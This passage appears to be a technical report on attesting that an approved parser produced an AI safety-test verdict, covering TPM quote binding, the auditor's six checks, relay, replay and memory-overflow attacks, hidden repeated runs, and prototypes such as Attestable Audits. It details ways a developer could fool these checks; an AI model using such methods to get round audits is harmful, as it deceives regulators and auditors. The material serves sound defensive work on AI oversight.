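In the safety test, the input is the 1,000 questions with their answer key, the output is the model's 1,000 raw responses, and the verdict is the score and the pass or fail result. The parser requests a quote with the hash *d* in `extraData`, or on other hardware, in REPORTDATA or its equivalent. These fields are small, but each can hold a hash. The TPM then signs *d* together with the register digest, so nobody can detach the verdict from the measurements.

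The parser and the auditor have to join the parts in exactly the same way. If the parts can vary in length, joining "1" and "23" gives the same text as joining "12" and "3", so two different records could share one hash. Fixing the length of every part except the last prevents this. Tsyrulnikov's format for Intel hardware puts the length before each part that might vary and a label before the whole text, so that a hash made for another purpose cannot be mistaken for this one.

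The measured parser itself has to calculate *d*, because the TPM signs whatever *d* it receives, whether or not the verdict is true. If an unmeasured script collected the parser's verdict and then requested the quote, the developer could change the script to replace 70.0% with 77.8% before calculating the hash. The register would still hold 51 and the signature would be valid. The parser must also read the responses only once and hash the same copy that it scores.

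On a server with an ordinary TPM, any program with access to the TPM and the attestation key can request a quote with its own *d*. The auditor therefore has to know that no unapproved program could run, as well as that the parser behaves correctly. This is another reason to use a read-only image that nobody can log in to. The problem is smaller with an enclave, because a program outside it cannot request a report on its behalf.

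The method predates its use for AI. Sokolov, who ran a version of it on a software TPM, notes that Intel SGX enclaves already have a field for this kind of data. He adds that the binding works even when a model answers differently each time, because the hash covers the response it actually gave. When answers vary, however, nobody can confirm a response by running the model again.

If the model replied to multiple-choice questions with a single letter, a separate record for each answer would be a poor design, because anyone could find the letter by hashing A, B, C and D and comparing the results, just as they could with a setting that has two possible values. Tsyrulnikov suggests mixing a secret random value into the hash. An auditor would then need both the responses and that value to check them. When one hash covers 1,000 free-text responses, they are much harder to guess than a single letter.

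### A fresh report or an attested signing key

The parser can request a new quote for every verdict. Each quote then shows the registers at the time of that verdict, and the developer's software never holds a key worth stealing. The main drawback is that TPMs sign slowly. If a quote takes half a second, 1,000 quotes take more than eight minutes. The auditor also has to supply 1,000 nonces and check 1,000 sets of registers. These drawbacks don't matter much for the safety test, because the parser returns one verdict on the whole batch.

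A parser that decides whether an AI agent may take each action has to work faster. It can create a signing key when it starts and put the public key, or a hash of it, in the caller-supplied field of one attestation report. The auditor checks the report once. From then on, the parser signs each verdict with that key, and each signature takes an ordinary processor well under a millisecond.

Anyone who copies the signing key can sign false verdicts until the auditor stops accepting it. On an ordinary server, any sufficiently privileged program could copy the key from memory, which a trusted execution environment is designed to prevent. The report also describes the software only at the time of attestation, so software that starts an hour later may not appear in it. Similarly, Tsyrulnikov notes that in his own format the attestation usually dates from the start of the program, so a valid record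 does not show that a given inference happened when the attestation was made. The developer and the auditor can limit both problems by replacing the key often, with a new attestation each time.

The auditor also has to confirm that the key in the report is the one that signed the verdict. Otherwise the developer could sign a false verdict with any key and attach a genuine report from the approved parser. Tsyrulnikov describes another attack that works if the verifier skips this check, in which someone steals the parser's key and pairs it with an attestation document for different software. His format also forbids using the key for anything except signing verdicts, because someone might present a signature made for another purpose as a verdict. Each signed verdict also needs a nonce or its own unique number so that the developer can't reuse an old "permit".

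A TPM can also hold the signing key. Microsoft's *1.3.2.2 Key Attestation* describes how an attestation key signs the properties of a second key that can never leave the same TPM. A remote party then knows that every signature with the second key was made inside that TPM. The TPM can also restrict the key's use to times when chosen registers hold chosen values, so in the toy example it would sign only while the register is at 51. Nobody can copy this key from memory, but the parser again has to wait for the TPM's slow signatures.

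A fresh report is the better choice for the safety test because it requires one quote and less can go wrong. An attested key inside a trusted execution environment is more practical for a parser that approves actions, provided the auditor limits how long the key stays valid.

### What the auditor checks

The toy example can include the binding as well. Suppose that the auditor sends the nonce 17, the input hash is 22, the output hash is 64 and the verdict is a score of 70. The parser combines them with the same rule as the register, starting from 0:

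| Part | 7 × old + part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce 17 | 0 + 17 = 17 | 17 |
| Input hash 22 | 119 + 22 = 141 | 40 |
| Output hash 64 | 280 + 64 = 344 | 41 |
| Verdict 70 | 287 + 70 = 357 | 54 |

The parser requests a quote with 54 in `extraData`. The server sends the auditor the quote, the attestation key's certificates, the event log and the four parts. The auditor then makes six checks:

1. **Certificate chain.** The auditor follows the certificates from the attestation key up to a root key that it already accepts, and confirms that none has expired or been revoked.
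2. **Signature.** The auditor verifies the signature with the attestation key, then confirms the marker, the type and the selection of registers.
3. **Nonce.** The server's list of parts contains 17, the number that the auditor sent.
4. **Log replay.** The log lists 12, 30, 45 and 8. Replaying them gives 51, which agrees with the signed digest.
5. **Reference values.** All four measurements are on the auditor's list of approved versions, which has to come from a source that the auditor has reason to believe.
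6. **Binding.** The auditor combines its own nonce with the reported hashes and verdict, gets 54, and finds 54 in `extraData`.

The organisation that wrote the test can tell the auditor that the input hash should be 22. If the responses are secret, the auditor cannot recompute the output hash, but the developer has committed to one set of responses. An inspector with access to the responses could later confirm that they match the hash.

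Suppose the developer tries to turn the fail into a pass. It could run the altered parser, which scores the same responses at 78 after rounding. It could keep the approved parser and change the reported score from 70 to 78. Or it could reuse a report from last month, when an earlier version of the model scored 76 under the nonce 9. That report has an output hash of 31 and an `extraData` value of 14.

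| What the developer does | Signed register | `extraData` | Auditor's value for *d* | Check that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the altered parser and sends the true log | 52 | 62 | 62 | Reference values |
| Runs the altered parser and edits the log | 52 | 62 | 62 | Log replay |
| Changes the reported verdict to 78 | 51 | 54 | 62 | Binding |
| Sends last month's report unchanged | 51 | 14 | Not needed | Nonce |
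| Sends last month's report with the nonce changed to 17 | 51 | 14 | 31 | Binding |

The altered parser passes the binding check because it calculates *d* correctly for its own false score, so only the register check detects it. The swapped verdict and the old report pass the register check, because the approved parser really did run and the register is at 51, but they fail the binding check. An auditor who skipped the binding check would accept them both. The certificates and the signature are genuine in every row. Checking them detects other problems, such as an imitation TPM or an edited quote.

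None of the six checks identifies the machine that answered, so a developer might relay the auditor's nonce to a different server.

Reports from trusted execution environments need a few more checks. Tsyrulnikov says that a verifier vouching for a production system must reject hardware in debug mode, because an outsider may be able to read or change the protected memory in that mode. The verifier must also reject firmware that is out of date or revoked. It must require the record to list every register that matters, because the software that writes the record chooses which registers to include.

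Replaying a log correctly is difficult in practice. Google Cloud recommends using an established program and warns of a known weakness in how homemade tools use the log's event types.

### Formats for sending the result

If an auditor and a developer invented their own report format, every other auditor would need new software to read it. In 2025 the IETF published a general format, the Entity Attestation Token, as RFC 9711. It is a Proposed Standard, a firmer status than that of RFC 9334, which is informational. A token is a signed set of labelled statements, called claims, in JSON or a compact binary encoding. For each use, someone writes a profile specifying which claims a token must contain and how to check them.

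RFC 9711 requires tokens to have some protection against reuse. If the token carries a nonce, the nonce must be between 8 and 64 bytes long, with at least 64 bits of randomness. Tsyrulnikov stresses that the nonce must also come from the party that checks it, because a developer that chose its own nonce could prepare tokens in advance. The standard has no claim for a benchmark score or a block decision, so a profile for parsers would have to define one. An earlier draft let a device state its own security level. According to Tsyrulnikov, the working group removed that claim because such a statement proves nothing.

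Tsyrulnikov's Attested Inference Receipt is a profile of this kind for AI inferences. It is an individual Internet-Draft, submitted by one person and not endorsed by the IETF, and its intended status is only informational. Tsyrulnikov posted the first version on 1 March 2026 and version 02 on 5 July. Version 02 expires on 6 January 2027 unless he replaces it. The IETF has a patent disclosure on file for the draft, in which Tsyrulnikov names himself as the patent holder.

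The program that runs the model creates a signing key inside a Nitro enclave or an Intel TDX virtual machine and attests the key. After each response, it signs a receipt that records that inference. The receipt contains hashes of the model's files, the request, the response and the attestation document, along with the register values and a timestamp. The draft does not cover TPM quotes, AMD's reports, or attestation of the graphics processors on which large models usually run.

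The draft acknowledges that the signature alone proves little. It classes 12 of the 18 possible claims, including the time and the model's name, as statements supported only by the program's own report. Someone who holds the right material can check four others, such as the hash of the response. The last two, the register values and the hash of the attestation document, are meaningful only after the verifier has obtained and checked that document. Only the party that sent the nonce can rely on it, so a regulator who reads the receipt a year later cannot tell from the nonce when the inference took place.

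The software is also at an early stage. Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, wrote both implementations the draft lists and describes the main one as a demonstration. On Nitro, that program links the signing key and the register values to a single attestation document, as the draft requires. On Intel TDX, the receipt refers to a report made when the virtual machine started, while a different report covers the signing key. Under the draft's rules, those receipts count as signed logs and do not prove that the inference ran in protected hardware.

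The format only partly fits the safety test. It has a required field for a model's hash but no field for a verdict. A parser that uses a language model as a judge could record the tested model's responses as the request and the judge's score as the response, but a parser that searches for a letter has no model hash to put in the required field. The regulator might also want one receipt for the model's response and a second for the parser's verdict on it, but the draft leaves linked receipts to a future version.

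Another draft, *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), describes a receipt that is closer to a verdict because it ties the outcome of a decision to a hash of the request. Anyone can verify the signature offline with the public key in the receipt. That key does not establish who issued the receipt, so the verifier must get the issuer's key separately.

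## What follows from a valid report, and what does not

When a report passes all six of the auditor's checks, the auditor wants to conclude that this parser produced this verdict on this output. In the toy example, the conclusion would be that the approved parser gave a score of 70 to the responses whose hash is 64. This conclusion depends on six premises, and the report alone cannot establish all of them.

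### The argument, premise by premise

1. **Genuine key.** Real hardware holds the attestation key, and nobody has copied it. If somebody has, the report proves nothing, because that person can sign a register value of 51 on any laptop. Some physical attacks aim at this key.
2. **Sound hash.** Nobody can find a different program, or a different series of measurements, that ends in an approved value. Otherwise, the auditor would know what the register held but not what had run. The toy register has this weakness, since extending it with 91 turned 52 back into 51.
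3. **Complete chain.** Every stage measured the next before starting it, and the record covers everything that could affect the verdict, including settings. If the record omits something, such as a Python script that Linux treats as data, the auditor knows only about the software on the list.
4. **Isolation after loading.** Nothing altered the parser between its measurement and its verdict. If something did, the report shows which parser started but not which instructions produced the score.
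5. **Correct reference value.** The value on the auditor's list belongs to the parser that the auditor meant to approve. Otherwise a match shows only that the server ran whatever was on the list.
6. **Output bound by the parser.** The approved parser itself computed *d*, the hash that ties the verdict to the report. If other software computed it, the approved parser was on the server but the score may have come from elsewhere.

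Premises 1 and 2 make the register value believable. Premises 3 and 5 let the auditor infer from that value which parser started. Premise 4 extends this inference to the moment of scoring, and premise 6 connects it to one score. To check premises 3, 4 and 5, the auditor has to review the software and know where the reference values came from.

If the auditor is 95% sure of each of the six premises and the doubts are independent, the probability that all six are true is 0.95^6, or about 74%. In the worst case, where no two premises fail together, it is 1 − 6 × 0.05, or 70%. The probability also cannot be higher than that of the weakest premise, so an auditor who is only 60% sure of the isolation can be at most 60% sure that all six are true.

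Security advisories show that premises 5 and 6 can fail in practice. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists two examples from August 2026. Edgeless Systems' Contrast, which runs software in confidential virtual machines, generated policies that did not detect every substituted software image. Cocos AI, which runs AI workloads in such machines, could accept AMD reports in which the field for the caller's data was empty or missing.

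Constellation, another Edgeless Systems product, had an older flaw. It tied the caller's data to the machine's TPM but not to its PCR values, according to GitLab's *User data in TPM attestation vulnerable to MITM* (2023). Before version 2.5.2 fixed this, an insider with enough privileges at the cloud provider could have added their own machine to a customer's cluster. The attestation software Keylime used a fixed number as its nonce, which allowed an attacker to reuse old reports, according to Vulners' *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks*.

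### An attack after the parser has loaded

A measurement describes the parser as it was when the server loaded it. In the safety test, the parser then reads 1,000 responses from the model being tested, and the developer may have influenced those responses. Suppose the parser is a C program that sets aside a fixed amount of memory for each response and never checks whether the response fits. A long response could overwrite the neighbouring memory and, if carefully constructed, make the parser run instructions hidden in the text.

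Those instructions could replace the 70 with 78 before the parser computes *d*. The register would still hold 51, *d* would match the false score, and all six checks would pass. A second quote at the end of the test would not detect the attack, because the attack adds nothing to the registers.

GitLab's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) describes a real flaw with a similar effect. The Linux kernel reads a description of the machine's hardware from a set of tables, which can contain small programs that the kernel runs. In a confidential virtual machine, these tables come from the host, the computer the virtual machine is supposed to be protected from. An attacker who controlled the host could therefore run any code inside the virtual machine without altering the kernel. An auditor who checked the kernel's hash but not the tables would not have detected the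 attack.

The developer can reduce the risk of an attacker exploiting a memory error in the parser by keeping the parser small and writing it in a memory-safe language. Restarting from a read-only image before each batch removes anything an earlier attacker left in memory, but it does not stop an attack hidden in the new batch.

### A genuine report from another machine

The auditor's checks also do not establish which machine answered. Parno (2008), in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, called this problem the cuckoo attack. Malware on a user's computer forwards every request for the local TPM to the attacker's computer, which has a genuine TPM. The user receives a valid certificate and a valid quote, but they describe the attacker's computer. Parno used a formal model to identify several possible solutions, but concluded that no way of implementing them was fully satisfactory.

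Which server runs the approved parser matters much less for the safety test than it does when the parser decides whether an AI agent may act. In the safety test, any genuine server running the approved parser on the same responses produces the same score. With an agent, the developer could run the approved parser on a spare server to produce valid reports, while an altered parser on another server controls the agent. The auditor would have to confirm that the agent can act only with a permit from the parser that signed the report.

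A relay is also dangerous if the attacker has broken the protection of even one machine, because the attacker can send requests to that machine. An auditor could guard against this by visiting the server, recording its attestation key and accepting no other, provided the TPM stays in that server. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a way to prove which organisation a machine belongs to, so that the auditor does not have to know each machine.

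### What formal analysis has established

Researchers look for such attacks by writing a protocol as a mathematical model and having a program search it. ProVerif, a widely used tool, assumes that encryption and signatures are perfect and that an attacker can read, block, change and replay every message. It then tries to prove a property for any number of connections, and often produces an attack if the property is false. The proof covers only the model, so an implementation of a sound protocol can still be insecure, for example because it accepts an empty field.

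The result of a formal analysis also depends on where its model begins. Sardar's *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms* models attestation in Intel TDX and in Arm's equivalent, CCA. When the TDX model included the initialisation phase, it violated integrity, freshness and secrecy for the trusted computing base that Intel claimed. Earlier analyses considered only the attestation protocol, so they could not have found these violations. The finding suggests that an auditor has to trust more than the components Intel lists, but it is not evidence that anyone has forged a TDX report.

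In July 2026, SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported a much broader problem. It relayed an article in The Register and combined the findings of two papers on attested TLS. TLS encrypts most web traffic, and attested TLS adds an attestation report to the connection so that a client can check the software at the other end before sending it secrets.

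The earlier paper, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026), concerns the server's identity. In ordinary TLS, a server presents a certificate for its name. The paper examines Intel's RA-TLS and a draft IETF protocol, both of which send attestation evidence instead of that certificate. The client therefore checks the software but not whose server it is, so an attacker can divert the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. Slides from FOSDEM (2026), an open-source software conference, give the example of a server in a different data centre. The slides also show that an attacker can replay evidence that the server produces before the connection begins, as in RA-TLS.

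The later paper assumes that someone has fixed the diversion problem and finds a relay attack that remains. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, studied protocols that send the evidence during the handshake, the opening exchange in which client and server agree on keys. In its simplest form, the attack works like this:

1. The client connects to the attacker, believing it to be the attested server, and they agree on key *x*.
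2. The attacker opens a separate connection to the genuine server, with key *y*, and passes on the client's nonce.
3. The genuine server produces valid evidence containing the nonce, and the attacker forwards it to the client.
4. The client accepts the evidence and encrypts its secrets with *x*, which the attacker knows.

The researchers tested a property that rules out relay attacks. If a client accepts some evidence on a connection with key *x*, and the server issued the same evidence on a connection with key *y*, then *x* must equal *y*. They tried seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, using the client's nonces, the server's public key, a value derived early in the handshake, and combinations of these, and all seven allowed relay attacks.

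The model covers TLS 1.3 with Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which only the server proves its identity. When the evidence contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. Vulners' *CVE-2026-33697*, an entry on the flaw in Cocos AI, also states this condition. The key that encrypts the client's data depends on the whole handshake up to the server's last message. The evidence is part of that handshake, so it cannot include this key, which does not exist yet. The researchers conclude that evidence sent during the handshake may never be enough on its own to protect that data.

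Several developers accepted the findings. Cocos AI published an advisory in March 2026, and the vulnerability was scored 7.5 out of 10 for severity. In July the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its vulnerable implementation. The IETF draft was withdrawn a day later, and Edgeless Systems published an advisory the following week. Privasys, another vendor, moved to attestation after the handshake in September. In their September draft, Sardar and colleagues maintain that Contrast and Meta's private AI service are still vulnerable, and their list of advisories includes none from Meta. The draft is not an IETF position. Sardar is also promoting a rival protocol, which sends the evidence after the handshake and is still undergoing formal analysis, according to the abstract of Sardar's talk, also called *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*.

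Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, called the research excellent but objected to the headlines. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke one way of tying attestation to a connection, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. Anjuna has a commercial reason to make this distinction, but the papers support it.

A more substantial disagreement concerns how an attacker would get the private key. Under the assumptions of *TEE Anchor*, this requires a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues answer that a software bug or poor random numbers could also expose the key. They cite AMD Zen 5 processors that could return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success, but they do not claim that this compromised any particular attested connection. Their answer seems right for a parser on a general-purpose operating system, where much of the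 software could leak a key.

In the safety test, the flaw mainly puts secrets at risk. An auditor who sent confidential questions over such a connection might be sending them to the developer. The hardware's signature prevents the attacker from changing a verdict that the parser had already put into a fresh report, but it does not protect a verdict signed with a long-lived key.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, another way to protect the connection. TLSLatch attests the origin of the key material the server is using for the current connection and holds back the client's sensitive traffic until that check succeeds.

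### Runs that the developer does not disclose

A developer can also mislead the auditor with reports that are all true. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of passing the safety test on any one run, because its answers vary. The developer runs the test 20 times, gets a valid report each time, and sends only the best. The chance that all 20 runs fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one pass is:

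`1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%`

Five runs would give a 41% chance and ten would give 65%. These figures assume that the runs are independent.

The developer's gain from repeated runs depends on how close the model is to the threshold. If each of the 1,000 answers is an independent draw, a model that is right 73.2% of the time has about a 10% chance of reaching 75% in a single run. A model that is right 70% of the time has less than a 1 in 3,000 chance, so 20 runs would hardly help. The developer might do better by changing the prompt between runs, unless the auditor has fixed the prompt as part of the input.

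The auditor's nonce does not prevent this, because the developer can use the same nonce for all 20 runs. There are several possible remedies.

Before the test, the developer sends the auditor a hash of the model and its settings and names the run that will count. This prevents the developer from choosing among different models or prompts afterwards. But the auditor still needs a way to tell whether the reported run is the one the developer named.

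A TPM can hold a counter that software can raise but not lower. The approved parser could raise the counter before reading any responses and include the new value in *d*. If the counter stood at 4 when the auditor sent the nonce, a report with 5 comes from the first run and a report with 24 comes from the twentieth. This works only if the auditor has fixed which server must run the test, since a second server would have its own counter.

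An outside party can keep an append-only log to which the parser adds one entry before it reads the responses and another with the verdict. A first entry with no verdict after it has to count as a fail, or the developer could switch the server off whenever a run was going badly. If the log shows 20 runs, the auditor can average them instead of accepting the best. Existing transparency logs usually record programs rather than runs. According to Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build of Private Cloud Compute, its AI service, in such a log. That log doesn't show how many times a build has run.

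All three leave a loophole, because the parser has no record of responses it doesn't receive. The developer could have the model answer the questions 20 times on another machine, score each set with a private copy of the parser, and give the attested parser only the best set. The counter would rise by one and the log would record a single run.

Closing the loophole requires attesting the model's run as well as the parser's. The auditor could then send a random number after the developer has committed to the model, and the attested software would use it to make the model's random choices. Repeating the run would produce the same answers, to the extent that the hardware repeats its calculations exactly. An easier option is to choose the questions from a secret pool after the commitment and set a short deadline. This limits how many practice runs the developer can do but does not prevent them.

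### From the program's identity to its behaviour

The parser may be wrong even if the developer discloses every run. The scorer that took the last option letter in each response, for example, would have produced a valid attestation report. A hash does not show whether a program computes a given function or whether that function is what the programmer intended, which Parno, McCune and Perrig (2010) treat as separate questions.

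*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes a similar point about AI agents. The same model weights can give different outputs on the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. A parser that searches for a letter is more predictable because its code and input determine its verdict, but someone still has to check whether the code handles unusual responses correctly. A parser that uses a language model as a judge needs the same check, and it can also give different verdicts on the same response.

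One answer is to attest a property of the software instead of its exact hash. Sadeghi and Stüble (2004), in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, objected that reports of exact configurations could help someone discriminate against particular operating systems and their vendors. In their approach, a trusted party translates between configurations and properties. For the safety test, a reviewer might certify that five versions of the parser all count unreadable responses as wrong. The auditor would then learn that one of those versions ran, but not which one.

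Chen, Landfermann and colleagues (2006) later designed a cryptographic protocol for the idea in *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation*, and Sadeghi, Löhr and colleagues (2008) proposed a version without the intermediary in *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party*.

This approach suits a developer who updates the parser often or wants to keep its details private. But the certificate is only as reliable as the review behind it, so the auditor has to assess the reviewer instead of the parser. If the reviewer later finds a mistake in one version, an auditor who doesn't know which version ran can't tell which past scores are affected.

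Vivek Haldar and colleagues proposed semantic remote attestation in 2004. *Property-based Remote Attestation* (Bechtold, 2005) explains that it also aims to avoid revealing the detailed configuration. Its method is different. The computer attests a Java virtual machine, a program that runs other programs and can monitor them as they run. The virtual machine then enforces rules on the application, for example by tracking where data goes. It could stop a parser from reading an unapproved settings file or sending secret questions over the network. Because it acts while the parser is running, it also offers some protection after loading. But it cannot enforce a rule such as "pick the letter that the model meant", because that rule is not about where data goes.

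The other answer is to prove that the parser follows a specification. Philipp had AI agents write checkers for solvers, which are programs that search for a solution to a logical formula. If a solver finds a solution, anyone can check it, but if it answers that no solution exists, there is nothing to inspect. Philipp therefore requires the solver to supply a certificate, a proof in small steps, and a checker goes through it. For one type of formula, the checker comes with a machine-checked proof of this statement:

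`accepted ⟹ ∃f. parse(b) = Some f ∧ ¬sat(f)`

Here, *b* is the input as a string of bytes. If the checker accepts *b*, then *b* represents a formula *f*, and *f* has no solution. A comparable statement for the safety test would be that whenever the parser returns a score, that score is the one the written marking rule gives for those responses and that answer key. Proving this would also rule out the memory attack described earlier, if the compiler preserves the properties proved.

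The checkers accepted certificates for all 3,726 solver queries from 20 software packages. The project also found errors in five solvers and three existing proof checkers. Philipp planted defects to test the system. The verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that controlled the agents' work let defects through in six places, which Philipp then fixed.

Philipp still lists a good deal as trusted:

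- the core of the proof software, its code generator, and the compilers
- part of the program that verifies the faster checkers
- some of the small parsers that read input files
- the code that prints verdicts
- the human review of the specifications
- the tools that stop agents from changing those specifications

A bug in the code that prints a checker's verdict can escape verification. In an early design, a checker with two exit commands swapped still passed verification, although it printed "verified" every time it rejected a certificate. Philipp extended the proof to cover the choice of verdict, but the last few lines that print it are still trusted without proof.

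Philipp's work does not consider attacks on the hardware, the operating system or the machine that builds the program. Attestation can reveal an altered operating system or parser. Each of Philipp's programs comes with a list of what remains trusted, but nobody outside the agents' environment has yet signed that list and tied it to the program's hash. An auditor who wanted to rely on both the proof and the attestation would need this link, because otherwise the proof might be about a different program from the one in the report.

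Philipp's system freezes each specification after review so that the agents cannot weaken it, but a frozen specification can still be wrong. Suppose the marking rule is to take the first capital letter from A to D that stands alone. A parser that follows this rule would choose A when a model writes "A is tempting, but the answer is B".

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, describes computational verification as the achievable goal. It shows that an output meets a stated specification given the inputs. Koomullil does not attempt semantic verification, which would show that the output is true of the world. The difference can be large. In one experiment, a proof-checked gate blocked only 67% of planted unsafe actions because its written conditions did not cover the rest.

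## Prototypes that attest the checking of AI outputs

Researchers have built several systems that attest some part of the checking of an AI system's output. Their experiments measure what the method costs and how much delay it adds, and show which of the six premises a working system meets and which must be assumed.

### Early systems

The idea of attesting one small program together with its data predates its use for AI. Flicker, which Jonathan McCune and colleagues presented in 2008, used a dynamic launch to run a small program separately from the operating system. Its reports covered the program, its inputs and its outputs.

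Mithril Security, a software company, later used TPM registers for much larger AI components. Its tool AICert certifies where a model came from, and the company's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* describes the steps. The training machine boots from a fixed image that anyone can inspect. It downloads the base model and training data, records their hashes in PCR 14, trains the model, and records the hashes of the result in PCR 8. A signed quote then links the finished weights to the data and software used to produce them.

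AICert's software compares most registers with known values, but it can't be given the expected values of PCRs 8, 14 and 15 in advance, so users have to check those by hand. A user who skips this step learns only that an AICert machine trained some model, not which model or on what data. Some of the hashes that users compare are SHA-1 hashes, so a developer could prepare two files with the same hash, show the auditor one and train on the other. The certificate also includes the amount of computation used in training, but that figure comes from the training software itself.

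BlindLlama, another Mithril Security project, ran a language model for customers who did not want the operator to see their data. The server recorded hashes of its code, the model's weights and its TLS certificate in the TPM, and the customer's software checked them before connecting. However, Mithril Security's *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)* warns that Microsoft's Azure cloud, which hosted the service, supplied no signed endorsement for the TPM's attestation key. Without that endorsement, the first of the auditor's six checks fails.

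Neither project attests a verdict. AICert's work ends when the weights exist, and BlindLlama's quote describes the server without mentioning any particular response.

### A whole benchmark inside an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe the prototype closest to the safety test. They assume that the developer will not reveal the model's weights, that the auditor will not show the developer the questions, and that the machine belongs to a third party that neither of them trusts. Their protocol has three stages:

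1. **Preparation.** An enclave starts from a public image, creates a key pair and puts the public key into an attestation report. The developer checks the report, encrypts the model so that only this enclave can read it, and uploads it. If the model is too large for the audit, the enclave makes a compressed version and publishes a report with the hashes of both.
2. **Audit.** A fresh enclave attests itself in the same way. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps the test code and the model away from the rest of the software. It then publishes a single result and a report in a transparency log.
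3. **Use.** Another enclave serves the model to the public. It refuses to run a model whose hash differs from the audited one. Each answer comes with a report that ties together the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

The parser is part of the test code, which the auditor uploads in the second stage, after the enclave has started, so the enclave's registers don't contain the test code's hash. The registers cover the public image. Software in that image hashes the test code and puts the hash in the caller-supplied field of the report. Anyone can rebuild the image and check that it does this correctly. But the test code is secret, so the public has to trust the regulator that the hash belongs to test code with a sensible parser.

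According to the paper's text, the report ties the result to the hashes of the model and the test, but the pseudocode for the audit puts only those hashes into the report and publishes the result next to it. A system built exactly to the pseudocode would violate the sixth premise, because nothing would tie the published score to the report. The omission is probably a slip, since the pseudocode for the third stage does include the result. The paper also says that its protocols leave out protection against replayed reports, which a real deployment would need.

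To test the design, Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, in an AWS Nitro enclave. They rounded the model's weights to 4 bits each to save memory. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of them attempts to provoke harmful output). They repeated the tests on two ordinary servers without an enclave and on a graphics processor (GPU), which ran the model with 16-bit weights. Speeds and prices are per token (a word or part of a word).

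| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary server, 4 cores | Ordinary server, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

Per token, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's introduction compares the GPU with the ordinary four-core server, not the enclave. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU.

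Most of this gap arose because the model had to run on a CPU. Isolation contributed little. The enclave was only 10% slower than an ordinary server with the same number of cores, although it cost about twice as much because it needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a production version on GPUs with protected memory could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they did not build one.

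Running the model in the same enclave as the parser prevents the developer from choosing which responses the parser receives. The model accounts for most of the overhead, since the parser only searches for a letter, which takes almost no computation. The auditor still needs a log of every attempt to detect repeated audits.

Fixing the random seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices, might make repeated audits less useful to the developer, but it may not make the scores repeatable. Schnabl and colleagues list one fixed seed for each benchmark, yet their three runs on general-purpose processors differed by up to four points on MMLU, a difference they attribute to random sampling.

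### What the unreadable answers did to the score

The MMLU prompt told the model, in capitals, to reply with A, B, C or D only. It often did not. The enclave's accuracy was 51.4% over all responses and 57.4% without the unreadable ones. If the parser counted unreadable responses as wrong, their number follows from these two figures:

- 51.4% of 500 is 257 correct answers.
- 257 is 57.4% of about 448, so about 448 answers were readable.
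- The other 52 or so were unreadable.

The software also skipped prompts that were too long for the model, so the true total may be a little below 500. The share of unreadable answers does not depend on the total. It is 1 − 51.4/57.4, or about 10.5%, close to the one in ten assumed in the safety test.

The counting rule thus changed the score by six points, more than the difference between any two of the three runs without a GPU. It may also affect the comparison with the GPU, because the paper gives both 54.6% and 58.9% for the GPU's model and does not clearly explain the difference. If the higher figure leaves out unreadable answers, the paper's table compares scores under two different rules. The gap between the two models would then be 3.2 points with unreadable answers counted as wrong, or 1.5 points with them left out, instead of the 7.5 points in the table.

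Anyone who holds the test code and can match it to the hash could use an attestation report to confirm which rule produced a published score. The organisation that writes the test still has to decide whether an unreadable answer should count as wrong, and an auditor who approves the parser's hash accepts that decision.

Compressing the model raises a similar problem. In a separate comparison outside the enclave, accuracy on readable answers was 56.2% with 4-bit weights and 57.5% with 8-bit weights. Overall accuracy was lower with 2-bit weights, mainly because the model gave more unreadable answers. The report from the preparation stage shows that the compressed model came from the original, but the regulator needs separate evidence that the two behave alike.

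On ToxicChat, another AI model, a small classifier, decided which responses were toxic, so its weights would need measuring too. It flagged 12 of the enclave's 500 responses and 13 of the GPU's.

The design relies on AWS, which makes the hardware and signs the reports. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so each reader can choose which report to believe. This makes it harder to pass off a false result, but it also increases the risk of leaking the model or the questions, because one broken enclave would be enough to expose them.

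### Tests with deliberate tampering

Schnabl and colleagues measured speed and accuracy but did not try to cheat their own system. Two other projects did.

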